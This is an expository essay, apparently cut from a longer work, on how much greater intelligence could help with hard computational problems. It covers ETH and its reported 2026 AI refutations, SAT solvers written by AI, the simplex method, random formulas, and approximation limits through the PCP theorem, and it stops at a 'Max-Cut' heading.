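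Impagliazzo also assumed that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants of the world know it. That assumption may not hold when one mind is far more capable than the rest. If P = NP and only a superintelligence found a practical algorithm, it would have all the advantages of Algorithmica while everyone else still trusted their encryption.

### Fortnow's Optiland

Fortnow thinks we are getting many of the benefits of Algorithmica without losing encryption, a situation he named Optiland in a Computational Complexity post (2020). His examples included the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs, AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and phones that recognise faces and translate speech.

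Fortnow developed the idea in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2021). At the time, machine learning still had trouble adding up long lists of numbers, and he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In November 2026 he noted on the Computational Complexity blog that AI now finds the proofs as well as filling in their details. Against that background, he asks what anyone would still need P = NP for, apart from codebreaking.

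Optiland can look contradictory, since encryption needs problems that are hard on average. Readers of the 2020 post pointed out that an approximate solution is useful for planning a tour but not for breaking a code. They also noted that codemakers deliberately choose large numbers that are hard to factor, whereas nobody chose the locations of Britain's pubs to make touring them difficult. Fortnow (2024), in *rethinking hueristica*, accepts that Optiland is therefore not Heuristica, because NP problems there are not easy on average, even though people can solve many of the instances that come up in practice. He says he has no mathematical description of those instances.

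*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) offers the partial explanation that machine learning models handle complicated processes by assigning probabilities to outcomes. For example, a model that can't decode encrypted messages can treat them as random bits, and no efficient method would predict them noticeably better.

Optiland is probably less complete than Fortnow suggests. A commenter on his 2024 post wrote that satisfiability solvers often fail in practice, but that people rarely publish the failures. Another said that small formulas that defeat these solvers are easy to write, and that the solvers' programmers ignore them because they don't occur in industry. Both comments support Aaronson's suspicion that heuristics look better than they are.

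Fortnow's own account of OpenAI's October results also suggests an answer to his question. The model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A practical algorithm for NP problems would have found a proof or disproof for each of the others, if one of reasonable length exists. Aaronson's Wikipedia search is another possible answer. Fortnow's argument is stronger for routes, schedules and layouts, where existing methods already give answers close to the best possible.

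The other half of his thesis, that encryption stays intact, is now in doubt. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current system survived AI mathematicians unharmed. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Engineers can replace a broken code with a stronger one only if one-way functions exist, which a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish.

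## How many steps hard problems need

If P ≠ NP, every method for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but the number of steps could still vary widely. A method that took 2^(√n) steps on n variables would not be polynomial, yet it could handle nearly 1,600 variables in 10^12 steps. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps, so it handles only 39 variables in the same number of steps. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) lists a faster method that takes about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), which is enough for 103 variables. How many more variables a better thinker could handle depends on how low that exponent can go.

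### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. If this Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) were true, better methods could lower the coefficient in the exponent from 0.386, but never below c. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each condition names up to k variables. Known methods saved less over 2^n steps as k grew. If SETH were true, this would be unavoidable, and for any constant d below 1 there would be some k for which k-SAT needs more than 2^(dn) steps.

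Theorists used these two conjectures to derive limits for hundreds of other problems. For example, a formula with m conditions can be translated into a friendship network of 3m people. A method that found the largest group of mutual friends among N people in 2^(0.01N) steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.03m) steps. If ETH is true, finding the largest group must take exponential time too. ETH also implies that the obvious way to find k mutual friends, checking every group of k people, is close to the best possible.

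SETH implies limits even for problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. One such problem is to find two lists with no items in common among N lists, which takes about N^2 comparisons if every pair is checked. A formula with n variables can be turned into this problem by splitting the variables into two halves and, for each of the 2^(n/2) ways to set each half, listing the conditions those settings leave unsatisfied. If a list from one half shares no conditions with a list from the other, the two groups of settings together satisfy the formula. Here N is about 2^(n/2), so a method that took N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which is impossible for large enough k if SETH is true.

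### The refutation of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The search took 14 million output tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as a hundred long books. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

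For every fixed k, the algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The factor log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, although OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound.

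*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example that has two conditions, "a or b" and "b or c". Each condition scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding up the products gives 5, the number of solutions.

Counting would be easier if the conditions had no variable in common, because a computer could count the solutions for each group of variables separately and multiply the counts. For 100 variables in two separate groups of 50, it would try 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. But both conditions here use b, and in hard formulas the variables can't be split into groups that share no conditions.

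The algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually. It introduces a number T and replaces b in the second condition with (1 − T)·b + T·c, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The total now depends on T:

- If c is true, the second condition scores 1 whatever T is. The first condition has three solutions, so these assignments contribute 3.
- If c is false, the second condition scores 1 − T when b is true and 0 when b is false. With b true, a can be either true or false, so these assignments contribute 2(1 − T).

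The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second condition becomes "c or c", so the formula splits into one group containing a and b and another containing only c. These groups have 3 and 1 satisfying assignments, which multiply to a total of 3. The total falls by 2 for each unit of T, so it is 5 at T = 0, which is the answer for the original formula.

For a large formula, the total is a more complicated polynomial in T. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value, slope and higher rates of change at several settings of T where the formula nearly splits, then uses them to reconstruct the value at T = 0. The split is never complete, so the groups remain linked through a few summaries of each one, such as how many of its variables are true, and the algorithm goes through every combination of summaries. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer settings of T means computing more rates of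 change. OpenAI's model found a way to balance these sources of extra work so that each group is a smaller fraction of the formula as the formula grows.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node is linked to every other, then merges the nodes in rounds. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each extra round squares the number of nodes and reduces the exponent by a constant factor. This factor is √2 with the best construction. Squaring the number of nodes doubles its logarithm, which explains both the √log n in the bound and why the improvement is so slow.

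Others soon found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within two days. John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively to explore ideas.

### When the new algorithm would help

The O in the bound hides a constant. If that constant were 1, with logarithms in base 2, the running times would be:

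| Number of variables n | Running time |
|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 2^n |
| 2^256, about 10^77 | 2^(n/2) |
| 2^1024, about 10^308 | 2^(5n/16) |

At 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than trying every assignment. It doesn't improve on the 2^(0.386n) method until there are about 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The actual constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its best algorithm tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. Beyond that size the algorithm uses a cleverer method, but it may still not be faster. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain until the number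 of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

Majdoddin tried to make Anthropic's algorithm useful on smaller problems. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many conditions as variables, he lowered the size at which it beats the best existing methods from 2^33858 conditions to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that it still needs about 2^(8.6 billion) variables to beat them. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern could beat them on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however good its constants.

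The refutation of ETH has not changed which formulas anyone can solve today. Majdoddin's limit, though, applies to one family of algorithms and not to 3-SAT itself. A superintelligence might find a different method that helps with formulas of ordinary size, and ETH is no longer a reason to think it won't.

### Why other NP problems gain little

The new running time also applies to some other problems. One is the camera problem, finding the fewest cameras that cover every street, because it can be translated into 3-SAT without many extra variables. Fortnow pointed out on the blog Computational Complexity that the travelling salesman problem can't be solved any faster this way, because translating it takes too many extra variables.

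Writing down the order in which a salesman visits n cities takes about n·log₂ n true/false variables, not counting those needed to add up the distances. With 2^256 cities, that is 256n variables. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithm's exponent would be only about half that number, giving a running time of roughly 2^(127n). An existing method takes about 2^n. The number of variables per city grows like log n, faster than the algorithm's saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems in which the chosen points must form a single connected network.

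Many other translations at least square the size of the problem, which wipes out the gain. Fortnow notes that speeding up every NP problem this way would require a method for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The new exponent grows much faster than that and eventually exceeds n^0.99.

Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm can solve any problem in slightly less than exponential time in T, if a Turing machine can check the evidence for it in T steps. But evidence often has far fewer symbols than the number of steps needed to check it, and then trying every possible piece of evidence is faster.

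### What survives of the results that assumed ETH

Results that assumed ETH no longer have a proof, but their conclusions may still be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of these results survive under a weaker conjecture from 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis. It is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The October algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis.

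The resulting limits are only slightly weaker than before. One example is the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn on a flat surface without crossings. Under ETH, the exponent in the number of steps must grow at least as fast as √n, or n^0.5. Under the older conjecture, it must still grow faster than n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues therefore reject a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and they list weaker conjectures to fall back on if it fails.

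In other cases the old limit was wrong. The cluster editing problem is to decide whether adding or removing at most k friendships can divide a network into separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that the problem has a method whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Other researchers then showed that this was impossible if ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such a method. The method needed new work because the faster 3-SAT algorithm did not carry over directly.

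For some problems, nobody knows whether any method is much faster than trying every choice. One is to choose one person from each of k groups of k people so that the people chosen are all friends with each other. Trying every choice takes about k^k steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the new algorithms aren't known to beat this in general, because the translations into satisfiability create either too many variables or overly long conditions. Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit as a separate conjecture.

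### Faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths

Two conjectures about much easier problems were also disproved in October. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A simple method takes about n^2 steps. It sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches inward from both ends of the list for two others that cancel it. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of n places, and textbook methods take about n^3 steps. Decades of work had sped up these methods only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n, and theorists had conjectured that no larger speedup was possible.

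*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that Claude found methods that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude also checked the main results in Lean. The practical gain is again tiny. Ignoring constants, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps on a million numbers, and would save half only on about 2^1250 numbers.

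The discovery came through reductions, which translate one problem into another. Theorists had reduced both 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about networks, which is to determine, for each pair of friends, whether the two have another friend in common. They meant this as evidence that the network problem has no fast method. Claude found a fast method for a version in which the possible common friends are a much smaller group than the others, and the reductions turned it into faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many related problems, including one used to compare the shapes of RNA molecules.

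Finding common friends amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers and looking up selected entries in the result. Claude's method skips the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different multiplication formulas and failed. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues found another method for 3SUM (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, 2026). They extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which refuted more conjectures.

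### Why experts had believed the conjectures

Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing these conjectures two years earlier, and he published the note after the conjectures were disproved, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He believed the conjectures about 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and because he personally thought none existed. He wished he had something like Cook's theorem to support them. For P ≠ NP, he had the further reason that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, which he found more convincing than the failed attempts.

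The failed attempts were evidence about the methods people had thought of, and the AI models found others. A superintelligence could presumably search more widely still, so a conjecture based mainly on human failure is weak evidence of a limit on its abilities. P ≠ NP also rests partly on human failure, but a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would be a far larger change than anything that happened in October.

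Gasarch suggested replacing the fallen conjectures with more cautious ones, such as that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a method that takes n^1.499999. Any method close to that limit would make a difference in practice, because on a million numbers, n^1.5 steps is a thousandth of n^2.

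## Worst cases and the cases that occur

Companies solve large satisfiability problems every day, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Chip designers use solvers to check that a simplified circuit still gives the same outputs as the original, and programmers use them to look for inputs that would crash their code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and conditions. Worst-case guarantees are useless at that size, because 1.307^n steps is a number with more than 116,000 digits when n, the number of variables, is a million.

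Formulas from engineering are rarely among the hardest instances. People build circuits out of modules with few connections between them, and fixing a circuit's inputs determines every other signal in it. A solver that exploits these regularities can skip nearly all possible assignments.

### Learning from dead ends

Most solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL ("clause" is the technical word for a condition). This formula is small enough to follow by hand:

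1. not-a or not-c or d
2. not-a or not-d or e
3. not-a or not-d or not-e
4. b or c or d

The solver starts by guessing that a is true. Every condition still has at least two ways to be satisfied, so nothing follows yet. It guesses that b is true, which satisfies condition 4, and then that c is true. Now it can propagate, or work out what the guesses force. With a and c true, condition 1 requires d to be true, and condition 2 then requires e to be true. But condition 3 fails if a, d and e are all true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

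A simple search would now reverse its last guess, but a CDCL solver first works out what caused the conflict. Condition 3 failed because a, d and e were all true, and e was true only because a and d were. So a and d can never both be true, and the solver adds a new condition, "not-a or not-d".

The guess about b played no part in this, so the solver jumps back past it to the point where it had guessed only a. The new condition makes d false, condition 1 then makes c false, and condition 4 makes b true. These values satisfy every condition, whether e is true or false.

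The new condition saves more work in larger formulas. If the solver had made 30 irrelevant guesses between a and c instead of one, a simple search could run into the same conflict about a billion times, once for each way of setting those 30 variables. The new condition prevents these repeats.

If a conflict remains when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution. The learned conditions then amount to a proof of this that a separate program can check. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) lists further refinements, such as restarting the search from time to time and choosing the next variable by how often it has been involved in conflicts. These heuristics work well when a few learned conditions rule out a large part of the search.

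### Solvers written by AI

The annual SAT Competition gives each solver about 400 formulas and 5,000 seconds for each. The 2025 winner solved 327 of them. Several groups have used language models to improve such solvers. A model proposes a change to the code, and the group tests the result on sample formulas and feeds the scores back to the model. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025), an early attempt, improved the score of a widely used solver called Z3 by 11%.

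In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents rewrite whole solvers over 70 rounds, starting from five entries in the 2024 competition. The agents saw only the 2024 formulas. On the 2025 formulas, their best solver solved 347 and the official winner 334 on the same hardware. Yu and colleagues describe this as beating human-designed solvers, but Green and colleagues note that the 2025 winner had also used a language model.

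Green and colleagues went further and had a coding agent write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, each drawn from a single source or type of problem. Each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. They compared each specialist with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family, using formulas the agent had not seen. The specialists were faster on 121 families, and about five times faster on average over all 189, including the time to check their answers. A general-purpose solver assembled from over a hundred earlier specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although a different solver won overall.

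On its own, a fivefold speedup would let a method taking 1.307^n steps handle only about six more variables. But results varied widely around the average from one family to another. On one family of parity problems, the specialist's score was 323,000 times better than the best general solver's. On a family of circuit problems with 520 test formulas, general solvers handled 499 and the best specialist only 341.

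### Pigeons, rooks and parity

The largest gains came from changing how the problem is represented. A standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which asks whether 11 pigeons can fit into 10 holes with no two sharing. It has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven conditions require each pigeon to have a hole, and another 550, one for each pair of pigeons and each hole, forbid sharing. A person can see immediately by counting that there is no solution, but ordinary CDCL solvers become extremely slow at around a dozen pigeons.

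A superintelligence couldn't make a CDCL solver fast on pigeonhole formulas by improving only its guesses. Every condition that the solver learns comes from repeating one step, called resolution, which combines "x or A" with "not-x or B" to give "A or B". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. This result is unconditional, so it would hold even if P = NP.

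It could use a different kind of reasoning, though. Count true as 1 and false as 0, and let x, y and z each stand for a different pigeon being in a given hole. The formula contains the conditions x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, so x + y + z is at most 1.5, and since it is a whole number, it is at most 1. Repeating this for larger sets shows that each hole contains at most one pigeon. The 10 holes therefore contain at most 10 pigeons, which contradicts the condition that all 11 pigeons are in holes. The number of steps in this proof is polynomial in the number of pigeons.

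Another short proof uses only true/false logic but introduces new variables. It moves any pigeon in the last hole to the last pigeon's hole, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. This turns any solution for 11 pigeons and 10 holes into one for 10 pigeons and 9 holes, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole. The new variables describe where each pigeon is after the move. Haken's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only ordinary resolution, which can't define new variables.

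Many of the AI-written specialists used this kind of shortcut. One detected that its formulas described placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved them unsolvable by counting rooks and rows. Green and colleagues also tested harder pigeonhole formulas, with up to 25 pigeons and holes that hold two to four pigeons each. A limit such as "at most three pigeons" can be written as true/false conditions in several ways. The longest and plainest was among the worst for general solvers but led to the fastest specialist, perhaps because it made the original problem easiest to detect.

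Parity problems are similar. Suppose that exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, adding the three statements gives 2(x + y + z) = 3, which is impossible because the left side is even. CDCL can need exponentially many steps to refute a large system of such statements, but the elimination method taught in school algebra takes polynomial time.

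The specialists used known algorithms rather than inventing new ones. Their advantage came from working out which algorithm suited a formula after its translation into true/false conditions had obscured the original problem. No hardness theorem limits this kind of intelligence on formulas like these, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at it. But it doesn't always help. When Green and colleagues put specialists into five real software systems, only two ran faster on new tasks once answer checking was included. For choosing compatible software packages, an existing tool built for that job was about 19 times faster than the specialist, even when the specialist's answers weren't checked.

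### The simplex method

Linear programming is the problem of maximizing a quantity subject to limits that are all simple sums. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cake, given its flour and oven time. With two products, the possible plans form a polygon whose sides are the limits, and if a best plan exists, there is one at a corner. With d products, the plans form a polyhedron in d dimensions. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better.

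In practice, the number of moves the simplex method makes between corners is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge takes the method through every corner. In 50 dimensions, the cube has 100 constraints and about 10^15 corners. Theorists later found similarly bad examples for nearly every other well-studied rule.

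Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap between theory and practice in 2001 with an approach called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the worst possible instance, and then a small random error changes every number in it. They measured the expected number of steps over these errors, for the adversary's best choice:

max over instances A of E[steps on A + σ·G]

Here G is a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, σ is the size of the errors, and E is the average over G. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, this quantity is at most a polynomial in the number of constraints, the number of variables and 1/σ.

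That version follows the outline of the shadow that the polyhedron casts on a flat surface. The turns at the outline's corners add up to 360 degrees, so if there are a huge number of corners, most of the turns must be tiny. Random errors make so many tiny turns unlikely. The bad instances therefore depend on precise relationships between their numbers that a little noise destroys.

This explains the method's success better than an average over purely random instances would, since real problems are not random. It still doesn't match practice exactly. Most of the numbers in a real linear program are zero, because most products don't use most resources, and the random errors would change those zeros too.

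### The 2026 results on linear programming

Klee and Minty's cube makes a particular rule take a long path, but a short one exists, since any two corners of a 50-dimensional cube are at most 50 edges apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions are at most n − d edges apart. *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) disproved this with a polyhedron in 43 dimensions with 86 sides. Known counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's limit only slightly, so theorists asked whether some polynomial in n and d would always be a high enough limit. Gil Kalai started an online collaboration on this question in 2010, but it did not settle it.

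*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture on November 24, 2026. For some polyhedra, the shortest path along edges between two corners is longer than any polynomial bound allows, so even a solver that always chose the best edge would need more than polynomially many steps. Like Haken's theorem, this result does not depend on any unproven assumption.

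The disproof has little practical effect. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts gives an AI system's estimate that the smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. She adds that the theorem applies only to versions of the simplex method that visit exact corners, while real software slightly shifts the constraints or the objective. She and her colleagues had already proved that a version that shifts the constraints takes polynomial time. The disproof therefore shows that shifting the constraints, which programmers adopted because it worked, makes a provable difference.

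Paths that cut through the interior of the polyhedron also avoid the problem. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) considers paths that can move in any direction an edge could have if the limits were shifted. With these extra directions, a polynomial number of moves is always enough to get from one corner to another.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time by a method unrelated to the simplex method, although his method is much slower in practice. The number of arithmetic operations it needs grows with the number of digits in the data, so giving prices to more decimal places could require more additions and multiplications, as well as longer ones. According to Huiberts, the other big open problem in the field was whether a polynomial method could avoid this. OpenAI released such a method, known as a strongly polynomial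 algorithm, on the same day as the Hirsch disproof. An unconditional limit on one way of solving a problem therefore doesn't rule out a fast method of another kind.

### Random formulas

The hard instances so far have had a pattern that a better method can use. Theorists generate instances at random to avoid an obvious pattern. In random 3-SAT, each condition contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. How hard the formula is to solve depends mainly on the number of conditions per variable.

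A solver soon finds a solution when a formula has few conditions per variable, because many solutions exist, and it quickly reaches contradictions when there are very many conditions per variable. The hardest formulas are in between, at about 4.27 conditions per variable, where the chance that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A CDCL solver can fail on one of these formulas with only several hundred variables, although the same program might solve a formula from a chip design with a million.

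The average number of solutions is still large where this drop occurs. Each condition rules out one eighth of the assignments, so a random formula with 100 variables and 427 conditions has on average 2^100 × (7/8)^427 solutions, or about 200,000. Yet only about half of such formulas have any solution. The average is high because a small share of the formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

Finding a solution can be much easier than proving that none exists. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used ideas from the physics of disordered magnets to solve random formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 conditions per variable. Their method can't show that a formula is unsolvable. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that if the number of conditions per variable is fixed and large enough, nearly all random formulas need exponentially long resolution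 proofs of unsolvability. Every CDCL solver therefore again takes exponential time to prove these formulas unsolvable, but no one has proved that every other method must.

### Gaps between good solutions

For some random problems, theorists can explain why a wide range of methods get stuck. Suppose each pair of people in a network of N people are friends with probability one half, and the goal is to find a large group who are all friends with each other. A simple method picks one person at a time, choosing anyone who is friends with everyone picked so far. Each choice roughly halves the remaining candidates, so the method stops at about log₂ N people, which is 20 for a network of a million. The largest group in such a network has about 33 people, and for very large N its size approaches twice what the simple method finds. Theorists have long suspected that no fast method does noticeably better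 than log₂ N.

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a reason in the early 2010s, working on a closely related problem. Take groups of 1.8·log₂ N friends, which is near the maximum, and count the pairs of such groups that have s·log₂ N members in common. Multiplying the number of ways to choose the people by the chance that all the required friendships exist gives an expected number of pairs of roughly

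N^(x·log₂ N), where x = 0.36 − s + s²/2.

If x is negative, then for large N there are almost certainly no such pairs. The value of x is negative when s is between about 0.47 and 1.53. Any two of these groups therefore share either less than about 26% of their members or more than about 85%. This is the overlap gap property, in which any two near-best solutions are either very similar or very different.

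Because of the gap, no stable method can find groups of this size. A method is stable if a small change in the network changes its answer only slightly. Suppose a stable method could find such groups. It is run on one network, then the friendships are redrawn one pair at a time until the network is completely new, and the method is run again after each change. The first and last answers come from unrelated networks, so they have almost no members in common. Each answer differs only slightly from the one before, so some answer in between must share about half its members with the first. But the gap also holds between groups from the partly redrawn networks, so no such answer exists.

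Many common methods are stable in this sense, including those that base each decision on only a small part of the network. For sparser networks, comparing several solutions at once lowers the barrier to about the size that the simple method finds. This is stronger evidence of hardness than a history of failed attempts, because it also applies to stable methods that nobody has tried.

The argument doesn't cover unstable methods, which can still be fast. Random systems of parity equations can also have widely separated solutions, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Elimination is unstable because changing one equation can change the whole answer.

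Random parity equations are easy to solve, even though they look as patternless as random 3-SAT formulas. Adding two equations that share a variable cancels that variable and leaves another parity equation, so a solver can remove variables one by one without the list growing. Satisfiability with two entries per condition is easy for a similar reason, since combining two such conditions gives another with at most two entries. With three entries per condition, combining two can give one with four, and the conditions keep getting longer.

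More intelligence helps if a problem has a property like this that people haven't noticed. In Green and colleagues' experiment, the speedup depended more on the family of formulas than on how much the agent spent. If P ≠ NP, no such property makes every 3-SAT formula easy, but one might still make random formulas easy. Cryptographers try to design problems whose useful structure is known only to whoever holds the key.

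## Approximate answers and their proven limits

Satisfiability solvers and the simplex method are designed to find exact answers, but a planner can often use an approximate one. For many problems, theorists have proved how close to optimal a fast method's answer is guaranteed to be, and which guarantees are NP-hard to achieve.

The approximation ratio of a method is the worst ratio, over all instances, between the value it finds and the best possible value. For example, suppose a city wants to put cameras on as few street corners as possible, so that every street has a camera at one end or both. A simple method with a ratio of 2 picks a street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. The streets it picks share no corners, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them, and the method uses two. This proves the ratio without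 finding the best solution, because it compares the number of cameras the method uses with a minimum that every solution needs.

### From knapsack to friendship groups

The exact versions of NP-complete problems can be translated into one another, but their approximate versions vary enormously in difficulty. This is because a translation can preserve the yes-or-no answer and still turn a nearly optimal solution into a useless one.

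Knapsack is the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. If the values are small whole numbers, a computer can solve it exactly by building a table of the lightest way to reach each possible total value. Large values make the table too long, so the approximate method rounds them first. Suppose there are n items and the most valuable one that fits is worth V. The method rounds every value down to a multiple of V/(100n), which loses at most V/100 in total. The best answer is worth at least V, so the loss is at most 1%. The table then has about 100·n³ entries, or a hundred million for 100 items. A guarantee of 0.1% requires a table ten times as large.

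Max-3-SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many conditions of a 3-SAT formula as possible. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of them on average. A fast method can always do at least as well by setting one variable at a time, choosing the value that gives the higher average when the remaining variables are set at random. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies all the conditions. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more than a random assignment achieves on average.

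One example of the set cover problem is finding the fewest fire stations that bring all n neighborhoods of a city within reach. A simple method keeps adding the station that reaches the most uncovered neighborhoods. If the minimum is k stations, one of them always reaches at least 1/k of the neighborhoods still uncovered, so the method covers them all after about k·ln n steps. It uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of stations, or roughly 7 times for a thousand neighborhoods. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that guaranteeing a ratio of even 0.99·ln n is NP-hard.

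The largest group of mutual friends among N people is far harder to approximate. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to guarantee finding a group whose size is within a factor of N^0.99 of the largest. For a million people, that factor is about 870,000, while picking any one person, as a group of one, already guarantees a factor of at most a million.

### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

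Cook's theorem is not enough to prove results like these. Its translation turns a "no" instance into a formula with no solution, but some assignment might still satisfy all but one of a million conditions. Finding such an assignment would not show whether the original answer was yes or no. To prove that approximation is hard, theorists need a translation with a gap, in which every assignment to an unsolvable formula breaks at least a fixed fraction of the conditions.

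The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and others proved in 1992, gives a way to write the evidence for a yes answer to any problem in NP so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, chosen at random. Correct evidence always passes, and if the true answer is no, any supposed evidence fails at least half the time. Each possible random choice amounts to a condition on a few bits. Together, these conditions form a formula that has a solution if the answer is yes, and in which every assignment breaks at least half the conditions if the answer is no. Splitting them into conditions with three variables lowers that half to a smaller fixed fraction.

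Suppose the gap is 1%, meaning that at most 99% of the conditions in an unsolvable formula can be satisfied together. A method that always reached 99.5% of the possible maximum would satisfy at least 99.5% of the conditions in a solvable formula. Counting the satisfied conditions would then answer the original question, so guaranteeing 99.5% of the maximum is NP-hard.

In 2005, Dinur found a simpler proof of the PCP theorem that widens the gap in rounds. If a formula with m conditions is unsatisfiable, the best assignment may break only one of them. Each round combines conditions that lie a few steps apart in the network of shared variables, so that a combined condition fails if any of its parts fails, then rewrites the combinations as small conditions. A round at least doubles the fraction of broken conditions, until it reaches a fixed level, and multiplies the formula's length by a constant.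 The number of rounds therefore grows at most logarithmically with m, to about 20 for a million conditions, and the formula's length stays polynomial.

The friendship problem is so hard to approximate because a small gap in group size can be turned into a large one. In the friendship network that represents a 3-SAT formula, the size of the largest group equals the largest number of conditions that one assignment can satisfy, so a 1% gap in the formula becomes a 1% gap in group size. Each member of a second network is a list of 69 people from the first. Two lists are friends if, in every position, their people are friends or the same person. If the largest group in the first network has g members, the largest in the second has g^69. Since 0.99^69 is about one half, the 1% gap becomes a factor of two, and longer lists give larger factors.

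### Max-Cut

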